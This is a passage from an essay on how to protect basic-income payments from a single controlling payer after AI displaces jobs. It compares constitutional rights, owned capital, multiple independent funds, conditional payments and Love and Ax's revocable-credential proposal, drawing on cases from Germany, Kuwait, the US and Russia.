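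In November 2025 the Marshall Islands, a Pacific country of about 40,000 people, began paying every resident citizen about $200 every three months. The money comes from a trust fund set up under the Compact of Free Association, the country's treaty with the United States. The fund is a firmer source than an annual budget, but citizens have no constitutional right to the income. The payments also depend partly on an agreement with a government that Marshallese voters can't remove. For now, they total about $800 a year, which is too little to live on, so the threat of losing them wouldn't give anyone much power over recipients.

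### Who could stop the payment, and why?

The best way to compare protections against a single payer is to ask who could take the benefit away and on what grounds. But the stronger the protection, the less useful the benefit is for making people behave.

| Remedy | Who could withdraw the benefit, and on what grounds | What order it would buy | What freedom it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional entitlement | Lawmakers or voters, by amending the constitution; a court, on grounds the constitution allows | Less crime caused by desperation, but no new reason to behave | Little for recipients; future voters would have less control of the budget |
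| Individually owned capital | A court, to collect a debt or fine; the owner, by selling it | People would have property to protect | Little, unless the state banned people from selling |
| Several independent payers | Each payer, but only its own share and under its own rules | Some, if each payer set reasonable conditions | Some privacy, since each payer might check on recipients |
| Conditional payments | Officials, when someone breaks a condition | Compliance with rules that officials can check | Control over one's time, especially for people with no other income |
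| Revocable credentials | The issuing body, when someone breaks its standards | Something like the hold a career has, among people who value the credential | Independence from the body, which could shut people out of much of economic life |

A constitutional right to an income can protect people without ruling out every condition. Germany's constitution protects human dignity, which its highest court takes to include a minimum income. German job centres used to cut the benefit by 30%, 60% or 100% when people repeatedly failed to meet their obligations. In 2019 the court allowed cuts of up to 30% but struck down the larger ones in their existing form. It left some room for harsher penalties for people who refuse a suitable job that is actually available. In 2024 parliament allowed job centres to withhold the whole standard payment, but not rent, for up to two months in such cases.

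A constitution protects people only while the authorities obey it. In May 2024, Kuwait's emir dissolved parliament and suspended parts of the constitution, shortly before the country's mass revocations of citizenship accelerated. A ruler who no longer needed people's work or taxes might get away with such a suspension more easily.

A government can also protect benefits by ordinary law. The American lawyer Charles Reich argued in *The New Property* (1964) that the state handed out so many pensions, licences and jobs that it could use them to control people. He wanted the law to treat many of these benefits as property. The Supreme Court partly adopted this view in 1970, when it ruled in Goldberg v. Kelly that officials must offer welfare recipients a hearing before stopping their payments. A hearing helps someone whom an official has treated unfairly, but it doesn't stop lawmakers from abolishing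 the benefit.

Actual property is harder for a government to take, which is an advantage of Sam Altman's proposal, reported by Mureithi, that people own a share of what AI produces. But the share would need to be large. If each Norwegian owned $300,000 of the country's oil fund and spent 3% of it a year, they would have only $9,000 a year to live on.

People can also lose what they own. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash, and a few investors gained control of valuable firms. A ban on selling would prevent this, but owners would have to accept whatever dividends the company's managers chose to pay. If most people's shares were in one company or fund, its managers could become a single payer.

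With several payers, no single one could ruin anyone. Suppose Denise gets $1,000 a month from each of three funds and needs $1,800 to live. If one fund stopped paying her, she would still get by. If each has a 5% chance of stopping her payment in a given year, and they decide independently, she has about a 14% chance of losing at least one payment but only a one in 8,000 chance of losing all three. She would lose part of her income more often than with a single payer, but would be much less likely to lose all of it.

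But the funds would have to be independent of one another. If they shared a blacklist, she could lose all three payments at once, much as many public offices with the same list could make trouble for the Venezuelan signers. The law might have to forbid the funds from sharing information about recipients' conduct, though this would make fraud harder to detect.

### A credential worth losing

Love and Ax regard employment as the main thing that makes people obey rules, and they want to replace it with another stake in conformity. They propose a professional credential that people would have to maintain through training and that the issuing body could revoke. It would control access to insurance, business partnerships and recognition by institutions. Insurance premiums would fund the scheme, and its governing body would have three chambers, representing credential holders, the organisations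 that rely on them, and public institutions.

The proposal tries to supply some things a basic income doesn't. Courses and regular renewals would give people a routine, and a professional community could give them colleagues and status. If Jahoda was right about what people miss when they lose their jobs, these could help even people who would never have broken a rule.

But Love and Ax's own diagnosis makes the credential look fragile. They fear that AI will make existing qualifications worthless, leaving radiologists with certificates for work nobody needs them to do. The same could happen to a new credential for working alongside AI. Losing it would then hurt people only because the scheme's designers had chosen to make insurance and other necessities depend on it.

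A single issuer of the credential would also recreate the problem of the single payer, because anyone who lost the credential could be refused by every insurer and business partner at once. Competing issuers would give people an alternative but weaken the threat of revocation. People without a credential would have no chamber of their own in the governing body.

Love and Ax point to medieval guilds, which could expel members for bad work, as proof that such a system can last. Guilds did last for centuries, but the historian Sheilagh Ogilvie argues in *The European Guilds* (2019) that they mostly served their own members, limiting competition and shutting out women, Jews and migrants.

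Love and Ax tested the credential in a computer simulation built on their own assumptions, and even there the results were mixed. After three years, the crime rate was 2.2% with credentials and 8.7% without them. By year five, the gap had narrowed, with rates of 8.3% and 13.5%, and 83% of displaced people were trading on the black market even with the scheme in place.

A government could get some of the same restraint with less risk by combining the other remedies. Suppose the constitution guaranteed Denise $2,000 a month that nobody could withhold, and she received another $1,000 that a court could suspend if it convicted her of a crime. Suspending the extra money for ten months would cost her $10,000, the same as losing her job as a bus driver, but she could still pay for food and rent. Officials who disliked her opinions could not stop either payment, provided that the courts were independent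 and parliament didn't make those opinions a crime.
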